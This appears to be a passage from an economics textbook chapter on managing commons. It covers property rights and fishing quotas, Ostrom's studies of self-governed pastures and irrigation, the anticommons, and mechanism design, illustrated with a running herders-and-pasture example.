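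Demsetz's evidence came from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, who studied the Montagnais, an Indigenous people living around Quebec. Jesuit missionaries who wrote about them in the 1630s and 1640s described nothing like private land. People then hunted mainly for food and their own clothing, so one hunter's success did little harm to the others. The fur trade raised the value of each animal, and hunting increased sharply. By the early eighteenth century, families around Quebec were marking off hunting grounds by cutting their crests into trees. A starving person could still kill another's beaver but had to leave the fur and the tail. The oldest and most complete family territories lay near the early centres of the trade.

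No family hunting territories appeared on the south-western plains, where the animals grazed over huge distances and had little commercial value. Forest animals, by contrast, stay in small areas, so a family that spared them could expect to find them again. Some families in Labrador hunted a different quarter of their land each year and kept a tract in the middle as a reserve.

The match between trade and territory is good evidence that value matters. The theory explains when property is worth creating, but it explains little about how people agree on who gets which field. A herder due to get the boggy corner could hold up a division that would bring the five of them 1,600 a season. Demsetz accepted that the process might be hit-and-miss, but thought that societies that care about efficiency would keep the arrangements that worked.

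### Freedom or missing ownership

Karpoff (2021) argues in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’ – Hardin vs. the Property Rights Theorists* that Hardin got the cause wrong. Hardin blamed freedom in a world of limited capacity, so he looked for ways to restrict what people do. Gordon, Scott, Coase and Demsetz blamed use rights that exclude nobody, so they looked for ways to assign rights and let people trade them.

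In 1976 the United States claimed control of fishing within 200 miles of its coast, and supporters expected the stocks to recover once foreign fleets had left. Overfishing continued because most of the fisheries remained open to any American boat. A limit on total use can save the resource but still waste the surplus. Suppose an authority allows 60 animals on the pasture and admits them first come, first served. Each place is worth 60 a season, so a herder will spend up to 60 to get it, by buying a faster truck or camping at the gate. At worst the herders spend the whole 3,600 on getting in, so the grass stays healthy but they gain nothing from it.

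Karpoff believes he is the first to criticise Hardin's basic account of the problem, but that seems too strong, since Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop had already distinguished open access from shared ownership in 1975. Hardin also listed private property among his remedies, as Karpoff acknowledges. But Karpoff's point about wasted effort does add to Hardin's account, which was concerned only with overgrazing.

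"Ownership" is also too imprecise a word for what the herders might hold. In 1992 two political scientists, Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, split it into five rights. On the pasture, these would be the rights to enter it, graze animals there, decide how the herders use and improve it, decide who may join them, and sell or lease those last two rights. People can hold some of these without the others. For example, a village may have complete control of its pasture but no right to sell it.

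### Owning a share of the catch

Nobody can fence fish in the open sea, so governments have created a narrower right. Officials set a total catch for the year and divide it into shares. Under a transferable quota, each holder may fish the share, lease it out or sell it. Americans call this and similar systems "catch shares". In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the holder may take fish and sell that right, but the government still decides the total catch.

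A quota doesn't change incentives as thoroughly as a fence, because a herder with permits for twelve animals still gains by sneaking in a thirteenth. Quotas therefore need inspectors, as any limit does, but they remove herders' reason to rush to graze the pasture before others do.

Fishers had a strong reason to race under the older system, in which the season closed as soon as the fleet had landed its total allowed catch. Alaska's halibut fishery in the early 1990s was the best-known case. *Slowing the race to fish* explains that racing makes fishers buy bigger boats than they need and go out in dangerous weather. They also land so much at once that buyers freeze or can fish that would have sold for more fresh.

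Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, matched each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that did not adopt them at the same time. They then compared how the spread of the catch over the year changed in each pair. With catch shares, fishers took about a month longer on average to land 80 per cent of the catch.

The season became shorter in a handful of fisheries, mostly those for cheaper fish caught by boats that also held quota for more valuable species. In *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*, Birkenbach suggests that crews hurried to catch the cheap fish so they would have time to pursue the expensive ones carefully.

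### Do quotas prevent collapse?

Slower fishing saves money and probably lives, but it doesn't necessarily protect fish stocks. Costello et al. (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, looked for an effect of transferable quotas on stocks, using catch records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 per cent of its highest catch to date. By 2003 about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed. The rate among the 121 fisheries with transferable quotas was about half the rate among those without them.

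Governments may have given quotas to fisheries that were already healthier, so Costello et al. matched quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or of the same type of fish. Without quotas, the share of fisheries that had collapsed was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and each year under quotas offset roughly that increase. Costello et al. estimated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9 per cent would have collapsed by 2003.

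Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, found a flaw in this kind of comparison. Fisheries that later received quotas were already pulling ahead of the others before the quotas began. They followed some 800 species in the waters of more than 150 countries and controlled for changes in national income, population and the general state of each country's fisheries. These controls brought the trends before quotas closer together but did not fully align them. With the controls, quotas lowered the chance that a fishery was collapsed by about 7 percentage points on average. The benefit was small for the first decade or more, then reached 7 points after 15 years, 11 after 20 and 21 after 26.

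They also estimated the effect of quotas using the permits that neighbouring countries had introduced for resources such as water and forests. A country whose neighbours trade forest permits is more likely to adopt fishing quotas, but a neighbour's forest permits should have no direct effect on its fish. Differences in quotas that trace back to the neighbours therefore can't come from the health of the fish. Two versions of this method gave effects of 13 and 15 points. The effect disappeared with the fullest set of controls, although there still seemed to be fewer new collapses each year. Quotas probably help, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the 2008 headline suggested.

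Both studies infer the state of the stock from the catch, but a catch can also fall because tastes or rules change. When Isaksen and Richter used direct estimates of the fish population for a small sample, the pattern was similar but too imprecise to rule out chance. They report that earlier work on fish populations found weak or mixed effects. In a later analysis, quotas helped overexploited stocks and made no difference to healthy ones, which may explain those results.

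Transferable quotas did better than those that holders couldn't sell. The benefit was also greater where courts protect ownership well and where fish grow quickly. These two conditions seldom occur together, because many fast-growing species live in warm seas off countries with weaker institutions.

An enforced limit on the total catch can evidently bring fish back without property rights. Federal law in the United States requires managers to rebuild depleted stocks, whether or not anyone holds quota. *Regulating Biological Resources* (Frank and Oremus, 2025) compared these stocks with similar ones in the European Union, which only recently developed laws of this kind. The American stocks grew 52 per cent larger than the comparison implied they would have been without the law, and catches and revenue returned at least to their earlier levels. Property rights add most by stopping the race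 to catch fish before others do, and perhaps by giving holders a reason to lobby for a cautious limit, since their shares are worth more when fish are plentiful.

### Who gets the surplus

Every arrangement that brings the pasture's herd down to about 60 creates roughly the same surplus, but each may give it to very different people. The table leaves out the cost of fences and inspectors.

| Arrangement | Animals | Each herder earns | Outside owner or state earns |
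|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pasture, no limit | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Five fields, one each | 60 | 720 | 0 |
| 60 permits, shared out free | 60 | 720 | 0 |
| 60 permits, auctioned each season | 60 | 0 | 3,600 |
| One outside owner, who charges per animal | 50 | 100 | 3,000 |

With only 60 places, an animal is worth 60, so competing herders will bid up to 60 for a permit and keep nothing. The outside owner earns most by charging 60 an animal, and each herder then brings 10. That is slightly too few animals for the pasture, but the total surplus still rises from 2,000 to 3,500. Each herder loses 300. The owner could repay them and have 1,500 left over, but does not have to.

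Martin Weitzman gave a general proof in 1974 that workers lose when an open commons becomes private property, and *The distributive impact of privatization*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a simpler version. Suppose ten people fish a lake that is open to all and catch 100 fish a day, so each takes home 10. They get in each other's way, and nine of them would have caught 98, so the tenth adds only 2. An owner would pay no fisher more than the last one hired adds, and would therefore hire fewer people. With fewer jobs available, each person hired would also earn less. Weitzman concluded that people without property may sensibly oppose such a reform "unless they get a specific kickback in one form or another".

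The result has exceptions. De Meza and Gould (1987) described several cases in which everyone who loses free access ends up better off without compensation. *Conservation and employment creation* (Baland and Bjorvatn, 2013) showed that this can happen with renewable resources, because an owner may let a depleted stock recover, and a richer stock can make each worker more productive. But the outcome depends on the numbers. In the earlier fishery example, the most profitable stock needs half as much fishing effort as open access, so half the work would be lost. Quaas and Stoeven (2013) cite a summary of ten privatized fisheries in which crew incomes and jobs rose in some cases and fell in others.

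Free permits benefit only the first people to receive them. If permits last for ever and money earns 10 per cent a year elsewhere, a permit that brings in 60 a year sells for about 600. A young herder who buys twelve from a retiring herder pays 7,200 and earns 720 a year, no more than the money would have earned in the bank, so the surplus goes to the retiring herder.

Trading also tends to concentrate quota. If one herder makes 50 from an animal and another makes 60, both gain if the first sells the second a permit for 55. Many such trades leave fewer, larger operators, which is efficient but hurts harbours that lose their boats. New England's fleet consolidated after its cod, haddock and other groundfish came under catch shares in 2010. Simulations based on 286 of its vessels suggest that the switch also brought longer seasons, fewer closures and somewhat higher revenue.

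In Alaska's crab fisheries, payments to quota owners took a growing share of the boats' earnings. Daily pay for captains and crews fell slightly but stayed above pay in other industries, and it varied less from season to season. Some American fishing communities have responded by forming trusts to keep local access to fishing, according to *Advancing fisheries sustainability and access through community fisheries trusts* (2024). Regulators can also limit the concentration of quota ownership in advance, as they did for groundfish on the Pacific coast.

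There is much less evidence on who gains than on efficiency. In *Distributional Outcomes and Governance in Marine Fisheries*, Grainger, Nøstbakken and colleagues (2025) say that much of the economics literature has neglected the question.

### Fish that cross borders and owners in a hurry

Ownership works best when the resource stays where its owner can look after it. If a country limits its own boats while its neighbours fish the same tuna, it loses a little and they gain, as happens when one herder cuts back alone. In Isaksen and Richter's data for 2005, highly migratory species made up 10 per cent of the fisheries that adopted quotas and 26 per cent of those that did not.

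On the high seas, regional organisations of countries set catch limits for some tunas, billfish and sharks. Lawson and Smith (2023) point out that managers usually impose limits on stocks that are already depleted. A simple comparison of stocks with and without limits would therefore make the limits look harmful. To judge whether the limits work, Lawson and Smith instead estimated how each stock would have fared without one.

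Even when a resource stays put, its owner may make more money by destroying it than by preserving it. Suppose a herd of whales grows by 3 per cent a year. An owner of 100 whales can sell 3 every year and never run out. If the owner sells all 100 today and the bank pays 5 per cent, the interest is worth 5 whales a year. As long as the last whales are cheap to catch and the price holds up, an owner who cares only about money will wipe them out. The owner of a faster-growing stock has less reason to do this. In the earlier fishery example, an impatient owner let the stock recover less but gained nothing by destroying it.

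Costello et al. say deliberate extinction is theoretically possible for extremely slow-growing species but rare in practice. They cite a study that found it unprofitable under reasonable assumptions, even when the fish grew slowly. Owners who doubt that their rights will last may be a more common danger. Someone who expects the government to cancel their quota next year has the same reason to fish now as someone with no quota, which may be why quotas work better where ownership is secure.

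### Too many owners

Property can also fail when too many people hold rights over the same thing. In 1998 the law professor Michael Heller described post-communist cities in eastern Europe where traders sold goods from street kiosks while the shops behind them stood empty. So many agencies and private parties had rights over each shop that a new tenant could hardly get permission from all of them. Heller called this the **tragedy of the anticommons**, in which many owners can each keep others out and the resource goes underused.

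The pasture example can also produce the exact mirror image of Hardin's problem, with too few animals instead of too many. Suppose five owners each have the right to block any animal, and outsiders who want to graze must pay a fee to all five. Outsiders bring animals until an animal is worth only as much as the five fees combined. If the other four owners charge 20 each, the fifth earns the most by also charging 20, because a higher fee would drive away too many animals. The fees total 100, so only 20 animals come.

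The five herders on the open pasture keep 100 animals worth 20 each, while the five owners allow 20 animals worth 100 each, so the surplus is 2,000 in both cases. Each owner ignores the fees that the other four lose when a higher price keeps an animal away, just as each herder ignores the others' losses. If the five owners merged and charged a single fee of 60, the herd would be 60 and they would share 3,600.

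Along the medieval Rhine, nobles stretched iron chains across the river to collect tolls from passing boats, and successive emperors struggled to stop them. Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in 1998 that patents on biomedical discoveries could likewise obstruct research, though later surveys of scientists cast doubt on how often that happens. In early American aviation, the Wright brothers and their rival Glenn Curtiss held patents that blocked one another, until the government pushed the industry into a patent pool during the First World War.

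## Can the users of a commons govern it themselves?

Taxes and quotas come from a government, and fences divide the pasture. The five herders could also keep the pasture whole, bar strangers, agree on 12 animals each and deal with cheats themselves.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied commons governed by their users, an option that Hardin's choice between socialism and private enterprise had left out. In 2009 she became the first woman to win the Nobel prize in economics. In *Reflections on the Commons*, the first chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) objected that supporters of the state and supporters of private ownership each call their own remedy the only way. Both also assume that an outsider has to impose it, as if the users were prisoners who could not change their own rules. Ostrom did not claim that users who try to change their rules always succeed, and the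 book includes cases where they failed.

### Four kinds of ownership

Often only certain villagers could use a medieval English common, and many villages set a **stint**, a limit on the number of animals each person could graze. Feeny and colleagues cite several scholars who point out that these commons worked for hundreds of years and who doubt that Hardin's tragedy was ever widespread there. Only some villages enforced their limits well.

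Feeny and colleagues sorted cases from around the world by who held the resource. Open-access resources fared as badly as Hardin expected. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon and nearly wiped out the bison. But some resources became open access only after local rules were destroyed, as happened under colonial rule on salmon rivers in north-western North America.

Private ownership has a mixed record. In much of the United States, oil belonged to whoever pumped it out, so landowners above the same oilfield raced to drain it. They wasted money on duplicate wells and recovered less oil. Wyoming did better by requiring companies that leased land there to treat each field as a single unit before drilling.

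State ownership of forests failed in Nepal. The government nationalised them in 1957 to stop deforestation, taking many from villages that had controlled them. But it could not police the forests, villagers took what they could, and the trees disappeared faster. In 1976 the government began experimenting with returning control to the villages.

Groups of users have both succeeded and failed at governing a commons. Around James Bay in Canada, Indigenous communities' control of their hunting grounds has collapsed at least twice since the nineteenth century when outsiders moved in, and recovered each time the communities could exclude them again. Feeny and colleagues counted a case as a success if the resource lasted, whether or not its users could have earned more from it.

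### A Swiss pasture

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Families owned their fields, gardens and hay meadows, while the village owned the high summer pastures and the forests in common. Ostrom's account of Törbel relies on the anthropologist Robert Netting.

Only citizens could use the common land in Törbel. Under articles the villagers signed in 1483, an outsider who bought land there gained no right to the common unless the existing members agreed. A rule of 1517 said that nobody could send more cows up to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The winter hay came from private meadows, so a family's own land limited its herd on the common.

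A local official fined anyone who sent too many cows to the common pasture, and he kept half of each fine. Offenders were easy to find because the village already counted each family's cows at the start of the summer. It used the count to work out each family's share of the cheese, which herdsmen made from the milk of all the cows they looked after together.

If each of the five herders had enough hay for 12 animals, the Törbel rule would bring their herd down to exactly 60. If each had enough for 30, the rule would change nothing, because each would stop at 20 anyway. Counting every animal also means that a fine of 48 is enough to deter a thirteenth animal, whereas the fine would have to be 480 if an inspector caught only one cheat in ten.

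The villagers shared timber in a way that was just as easy to check. A forester marked the trees that were ready, and teams from the households felled them and piled the logs into roughly equal stacks. The households then drew lots for the stacks, so nobody gained by making one larger than the rest.

These villagers understood private property, since they used it for their fields. Netting thought common ownership suited land that produces little per hectare, is unreliable, is hard to improve and has to be used over a large area. It also suited land whose roads and barns take a large group to build and repair. If rain falls on a different part of the mountain each year, a family with one fenced plot may get no grass at all.

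The pastures stayed productive for centuries, though the grazing rules may not be the only reason. Late marriage, widespread celibacy and emigration kept the village small until the nineteenth century.

### Water in Valencia

Rain is scarce around Valencia in eastern Spain, where farmers have shared the water of the Turia River for at least 550 years. Eighty-four farmers who used two of the river's canals met in a monastery on 29 May 1435 to approve written rules, many of which were already customary.

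The right to water belongs to the land. Fields irrigated before the Christian reconquest of 1238 have a share, and most others have none. When water is low, farmers take turns, usually from the top of the canal to the bottom. Each takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none, and a farmer who hasn't opened his gate when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need come first.

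The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal himself. The syndic hires guards to patrol the canal. On Thursday mornings, the syndics of seven canals hold a court outside the cathedral, without lawyers, and decide each case on the spot. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision.

Records of fines survive from nearby Castellón, where farmers ran their canals in much the same way. The books list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Guards brought roughly two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest, and the accuser received a third of the fine. Most fines were no more than a few pennies, although stealing a turn at the water in a dry season could occasionally save a whole crop.

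Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had around 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 chances in all. The records show about 200 thefts a year, which is less than 1 per cent. If the guards missed three thefts in four, the true figure was still only about 3 per cent. (If they caught only one in twenty, it was 16 per cent, which is much less impressive.)

### Eight design principles

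Ostrom also studied mountain commons in Japan and irrigation systems in the Philippines. Their specific rules differed, so she looked for features that the long-lasting systems shared and listed eight **design principles**. She called the list speculative and was not yet willing to say that every item was necessary.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Otherwise, outsiders can take whatever the members save.
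2. The rules fit local conditions, and the work or money that users owe matches what they get. Farmers in Alicante can buy water by the hour because they have had a dam since 1594 and can find out how much is behind it. Valencia had no large dam until 1951, so its farmers took turns.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help change them. They see first when a rule isn't working.
4. The people who check on users are users themselves or answer to them. A guard who takes bribes or stays at home then risks losing the job.
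5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. A heavy fine for one lapse in a bad year can turn a cooperative neighbour into a resentful one.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Even a simple rule that each household must send one person for a day to clear the canal leaves room for argument about whether a ten-year-old counts.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a local rule can ask officials to overturn it.
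8. Large systems have several layers of organisation. Farmers on a side channel face different problems from those of everyone who depends on the main dam.

Checking on neighbours and fining them should, in theory, run into the second-order free-rider problem. Ostrom argued that good rules make enforcement easy. In Valencia, the farmer waiting for the next turn is already near the canal and has good reason to notice if the previous farmer takes too long. Checking also benefits the person who does it, because a herder who is willing to keep to 12 animals only if most of the others do needs to know whether they do.

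Small fines make sense for people like that, who know that a neighbour may break a rule in an emergency and that they may do so themselves one day. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles on a closed mountain. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late. Instead of paying the usual fine in sake, they made a donation to the village school. Repeat offenders in such villages could face heavier penalties, including banishment.

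During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village was secretly taking wood from the common. Witnesses kept quiet out of sympathy, the thieves took no more than they needed, and the forest survived. Grim trigger, a strategy in which users stop cooperating permanently after a single violation, leaves no room for such tolerance.

### Sharing the proceeds

Users can also change what each of them owns. Cole, Epstein and McGinnis (2014), in *Digging deeper into Hardin's pasture*, point out that Hardin's herders already live under rules. They own their cattle privately, own the grass once their cattle have eaten it, and can sell the animals in a market. If any one of these rules had been missing, the pasture might not have been overgrazed.

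A fishing cooperative in New Jersey set a total catch for its fleet and shared the revenue among its members regardless of how much each boat caught. The cooperative aimed to keep prices up on the New York market, but sharing the revenue also removed much of the reason to overfish.

If the five herders pooled their earnings in the same way, a thirteenth animal would lower the group's total by 1 and its owner's share by 0.20, so nobody would add it. As Lloyd saw, sharing also weakens the motive to work. This helps to limit overfishing, but it also gives people less reason to do necessary work such as mending the nets.

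### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), using a game in which eight people shared a commons. In one version, each player had 25 tokens a round. A token kept out of the commons earned 5 cents, and a token put into it earned 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group had put in.

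The surplus is therefore a quarter of X × (72 − X), where X is the number of tokens in the commons. This is the pasture's formula with 72 in place of 120, divided by four. The surplus is largest at 36 tokens. In the Nash equilibrium each player puts in 8, or 64 in all, and the group earns about 39 per cent of that maximum. If the players put in a total of more than 72, they earn less than they would by staying out.

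Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarised this version of the game and its later extensions.

| What players could do | Surplus, as % of the maximum | After the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Invest, with no talking or fines | −3 | −3 |
| Talk before each round | 62 | 62 |
| Pay to fine each other, without talking | 39 | Gain wiped out |
| Talk once, then pay to fine each other | 85 | 69 |
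| Agree on a plan and choose their own fines | 93 | Slightly lower |

Self-interested players should have done equally badly in every row, because promises were not binding and fining someone cost money. But talking helped a lot. Players discussed a plan face to face, then returned to their terminals and chose in private. Afterwards they learned the group's total but not who had cheated, so they scolded the cheat without knowing who it was, and this often worked. Players broke their agreements in 13 per cent of decisions. In an easier version with 10 tokens each, they broke them in only 5 per cent and earned close to the maximum.

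Fines alone were wasteful, and a few players seem to have used them for revenge, as in the antisocial punishment experiments described earlier. Fines worked much better once players had agreed on what counted as cheating.

The 93 per cent comes from only four groups. Six groups of experienced players could choose a plan and a scale of fines, and four did. Those four broke their agreements in only 4 per cent of decisions, so fines can't have cost them much. The two groups that failed to agree earned 56 per cent and had a 42 per cent cheating rate. The groups that agreed were probably more cooperative to begin with, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of choosing one's own rules.

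A later experiment avoids that problem because the researchers decided which groups could vote. In *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, DeCaro, Janssen and Lee had 40 groups harvest from a shared pool. Some groups voted on conservation rules and others had rules imposed, and in each case only some could enforce the rules with penalties. Cooperation was strongest when groups both voted and enforced, and it continued after the researchers removed the penalties. It was weakest when the rules were imposed and enforced, and it weakened further once enforcement stopped. The Colombian villagers who faced a weak government limit behaved similarly.

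Talk also did more than penalties in a computer game where players collected tokens that could run out, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

### Tests outside the laboratory

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies that bear on the design principles and found the principles well supported. They suggested splitting three of them in two. For instance, they separated checking what users do from checking the state of the resource, because a village can fully obey a limit that is too high.

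The same year, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld published a study of 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. They used a game to measure how many members of each group were conditional cooperators, and surveyed them about how much they patrolled the forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and patrolling was one of the main ways they did so. This is some of the best evidence that behaviour in these games matters outside the laboratory. But the finding is a correlation, and people may also learn to cooperate because their forest is well run.

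Wai Fung Lam compared more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers who ran their own canals, built from mud, timber and sticks, grew more than farmers on modern concrete systems run by government agencies. Agencies may have taken on the more difficult sites, so management may not explain the whole difference. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her Nobel lecture, Ostrom concluded from the Nepalese canals and from studies of forests around the world that governments do not always do a better job than users.

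### The problem of studying survivors

Ostrom chose her long-lasting cases because they had lasted, so the features they share can't show what kept them going. If every village commons in history had guards and fines, for example, the failures would have had them as well as the survivors.

She partly answered this by comparing them with fisheries and irrigation schemes that had failed or were in trouble, which met fewer of the principles. The review of 91 studies also goes beyond her original cases. But a third factor, such as trust, could still both keep a commons going and make it easier to agree on good rules.

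The commons that survived in her study had other advantages. Their populations were stable, and members did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity. Families expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, so they had good reason to give the future more weight than the 0.64 that grim trigger requires. A fishing port full of newcomers might do worse even if it adopted all eight principles.

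A commons can also last without being efficient or fair. Two researchers compared irrigation systems in eastern Spain and found that Valencia's centuries-old rotation was the least efficient and Alicante's system, in which farmers trade rights to water, the most. But a farmer in Alicante needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the irrigation assembly, and 63 per cent of the farms there were smaller than one hectare.

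### Beyond the village

Self-government becomes harder when one group shares a resource with others. Suppose a second village of five herders uses the same pasture. If all ten herders act separately, each keeps about 11 animals and earns 119. If the first village instead chooses its herd as a group while the second village's herders still act separately, the first village's best reply is to keep only about 17 animals in all. Its members then earn 59 each, while the other five herders expand their herds and earn 294 each.

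Every herder earns 320 if the two villages govern themselves separately, and 360 if they agree on a single limit. Researchers have seldom found overgrazing on Swiss alpine meadows, but some of the exceptions were pastures that several villages shared without any joint rules.

The atmosphere is a much harder case. Diekert sums up Ostrom's conditions for success as control over who belongs, social ties among users, actions that others can see, penalties that can increase, and a resource that doesn't vary too much. He finds that the climate meets almost none of them. No group can stop a country from using the atmosphere, and most of the people who emit carbon dioxide will never meet. A fisher can leave an unprofitable fishery, so at worst he earns nothing from it, but people can't leave the planet, so the damage they face has no such limit.

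Ostrom replied that large problems need **polycentric** government, in which many overlapping authorities make rules at different levels and none directs all the others. Local groups can try different rules at the same time, so one bad rule does not harm them all. Larger bodies settle conflicts between the groups, supply scientific knowledge, monitor the local systems and regulate resources that cross local borders.

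In 2009 she applied this to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and households need not wait for a global treaty, because cutting emissions often brings them benefits such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills. Those benefits are a good reason to begin, but once a city has made all the cuts that are worth making for its own benefit, it faces the same choice as the first village on the pasture. It would bear the whole cost of any further cut, and the rest of the world would get nearly all the benefit.

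Feeny and colleagues cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as an example of managing a global commons together. Fairly few companies made those chemicals, whereas almost everyone on earth burns fuel.

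## Can rules be designed when users know things the regulator does not?

The authority could set a charge of 48 per animal because it knew that an animal on the pasture is worth 120 minus the size of the herd. Suppose only the herders know the figure of 120, and the authority has to ask them for it. If they all say 90, the authority sets a charge of 36. Each herder then keeps 14 animals and earns 196 after paying, compared with 144 under the right charge. The authority collects 360 less, of which the herders gain 260 between them and the other 100 is lost to overcrowding.

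When permits are free, herders have a reason to exaggerate how many animals they need, because a larger claim may get them more permits. In *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, Baliga and Maskin (2002) describe the same problem with pollution. A government can use quotas or subsidies to bring a group of communities to the right level of pollution, but it has to know how much each community gains from cleaner air, and it may have no way to check.

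**Mechanism design** is the theory of choosing rules so that self-interested people who hold private information produce a wanted outcome. Ordinary game theory instead takes the rules as given and predicts what people will do. Leonid Hurwicz, who began the subject in 1960, described a mechanism as a system in which users send messages, true or false, to a centre, and a rule known in advance turns those messages into a decision.

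In 1972 Hurwicz added the idea of **incentive compatibility**. A rule is incentive compatible if each person does best by reporting truthfully. In the strictest version, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others report.

There are endless possible rules, but a result called the revelation principle makes the search for a good one much easier. Suppose an auction makes winners pay what they bid, and a herder who values a place at 10 would bid 6. The auctioneer could instead ask for the herder's true value and promise to bid 6 for anyone who says 10. The herder then has no reason to lie, and the result is the same as before. In general, rules under which people "put their cards on the table", as Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mechanism design theory* puts it, can achieve whatever any other rules can.

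### Three herders and two places

A small pasture has room for two animals, and three herders each want to graze one. A place is worth 10 to Anna, 7 to Ben and 4 to Carla, but only they know this.

The **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism** is named after three economists who worked on it separately between 1961 and 1973. Each herder reports how much a place is worth to them, the two with the highest values get the places, and each winner pays the loss that their presence causes the others. Without Anna, Ben and Carla would have the two places, worth 11 to them in total. With Anna there, Ben gets 7 and Carla gets nothing, so Anna pays the difference of 4. Without Ben, Anna and Carla would get 14 instead of 10, so Ben also pays 4. Carla pays nothing because she displaces nobody.

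Anna's report determines whether she wins a place but not what she pays for it. If she reports anything above 4, she gets a place for 4, and if she reports less, she misses out on a gain of 6. The same is true for Ben, whose gain is 3. Carla could win by reporting 8, but she would displace Ben and pay 7 for a place worth 4 to her. None of them needs to guess what the others will report. If winners paid what they reported, Anna would want to report just over 4, and she would have to guess what Carla would report.

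Like the Pigouvian charge, the payment equals the loss that a user causes the others. The 48 per animal was the loss that one more animal caused the other four herders, and Anna's 4 is the loss that her animal causes Carla. But the authority no longer has to know the damage in advance, because it calculates the damage from the herders' reports. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) gives the general formula. Each user pays the costs that the others bear under the chosen outcome, minus the lowest costs they could have borne without that user. The authority therefore has to find the best outcome once with everybody and once without each user, which makes four calculations for three herders.

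Sinn (1993) combined this kind of payment with a Pigou tax for a river that both carries away waste and supplies drinking water. Together, the two taxes lead the polluters and the people harmed by the pollution to reveal what clean water is worth to them.

The mechanism has weaknesses even on this small pasture. Anna and Ben could pay Carla 2 to report a value of zero, which would save them 8 in charges. The mechanism also assumes that a place is worth the same number of coins to Anna whether she is rich or poor. Without assumptions like these, it is much harder to get people to tell the truth. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, the only rule that always makes telling the truth a dominant strategy is dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins.

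### Money that cannot go back

The authority has collected 8 from Anna and Ben, and the herders would like it back. If it splits the 8 three ways, each gets 2.67, but Carla then has a reason to lie. By reporting 6.90, she raises the price of a place to 6.90 without winning one, so the authority collects 13.80 and her share rises to 4.60.

A refund is safe only if it doesn't depend on the herder's own report. The authority could base each herder's refund on what it would have collected if that herder had stayed at home. Here, removing one herder leaves two herders for two places, so nobody displaces anyone, the authority would have collected nothing, and the refund is zero. With ten herders and two places, the same method would return at least 70 per cent of the money.

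The mechanism can also collect too little money. Suppose the three herders are deciding whether to dig a well that costs 18 and is worth 10, 7 and 4 to them, or 21 in all. Under the same mechanism, each pays the cost minus what the others say the well is worth to them. Anna pays 7, Ben 4 and Carla 1, for a total of 12, so somebody else has to pay the remaining 6.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no rule can guarantee the best decision, make telling the truth each person's best strategy whatever others do, and balance the budget for every set of values that people might have. Wasting any surplus money is inefficient, and handing it out removes the reason to tell the truth.

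In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a scheme that balances the budget by weakening the requirement for truth-telling. Telling the truth only has to be each person's best choice on average, given what they expect of the others. But some people would rather not take part once they know their own values, so participation has to be compulsory.

### Trades that never happen

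Voluntary participation causes problems even between two people. Suppose Anna has a permit to graze an animal and Ben wants to buy it. The permit is worth between 0 and 100 to each of them, with every value equally likely, and neither knows the other's value. They write down prices at the same time, and if Ben's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

Anna gains by asking for more than the permit is worth to her, and Ben by offering less than it is worth to him. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences Prize Committee's background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, works out an equilibrium in which Anna asks for 45 if the permit is worth 30 to her, and Ben offers about 42 if it is worth 50 to him. They don't trade, although any price between 30 and 50 would leave both better off. In this equilibrium they trade only if the permit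 is worth at least 25 more to Ben than to Anna. They miss 44 per cent of the trades worth making, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gain.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under any rule, some worthwhile trades won't happen if both sides are free to walk away, neither knows the other's value and nobody outside adds money. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism would let every worthwhile trade happen, but only with a subsidy. If the permit were worth 60 to Ben and 30 to Anna, Ben would pay 30 and Anna would receive 60, so the subsidy would be 30.

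The theorem weakens Coase's argument that costless bargaining gives rights to those who value them most, whoever holds them first. A government that gives fishing quotas to the wrong boats can't count on trade to correct the mistake. But the problem shrinks as the number of traders grows, so a market with many quota holders should work much better than bargaining between Anna and Ben.

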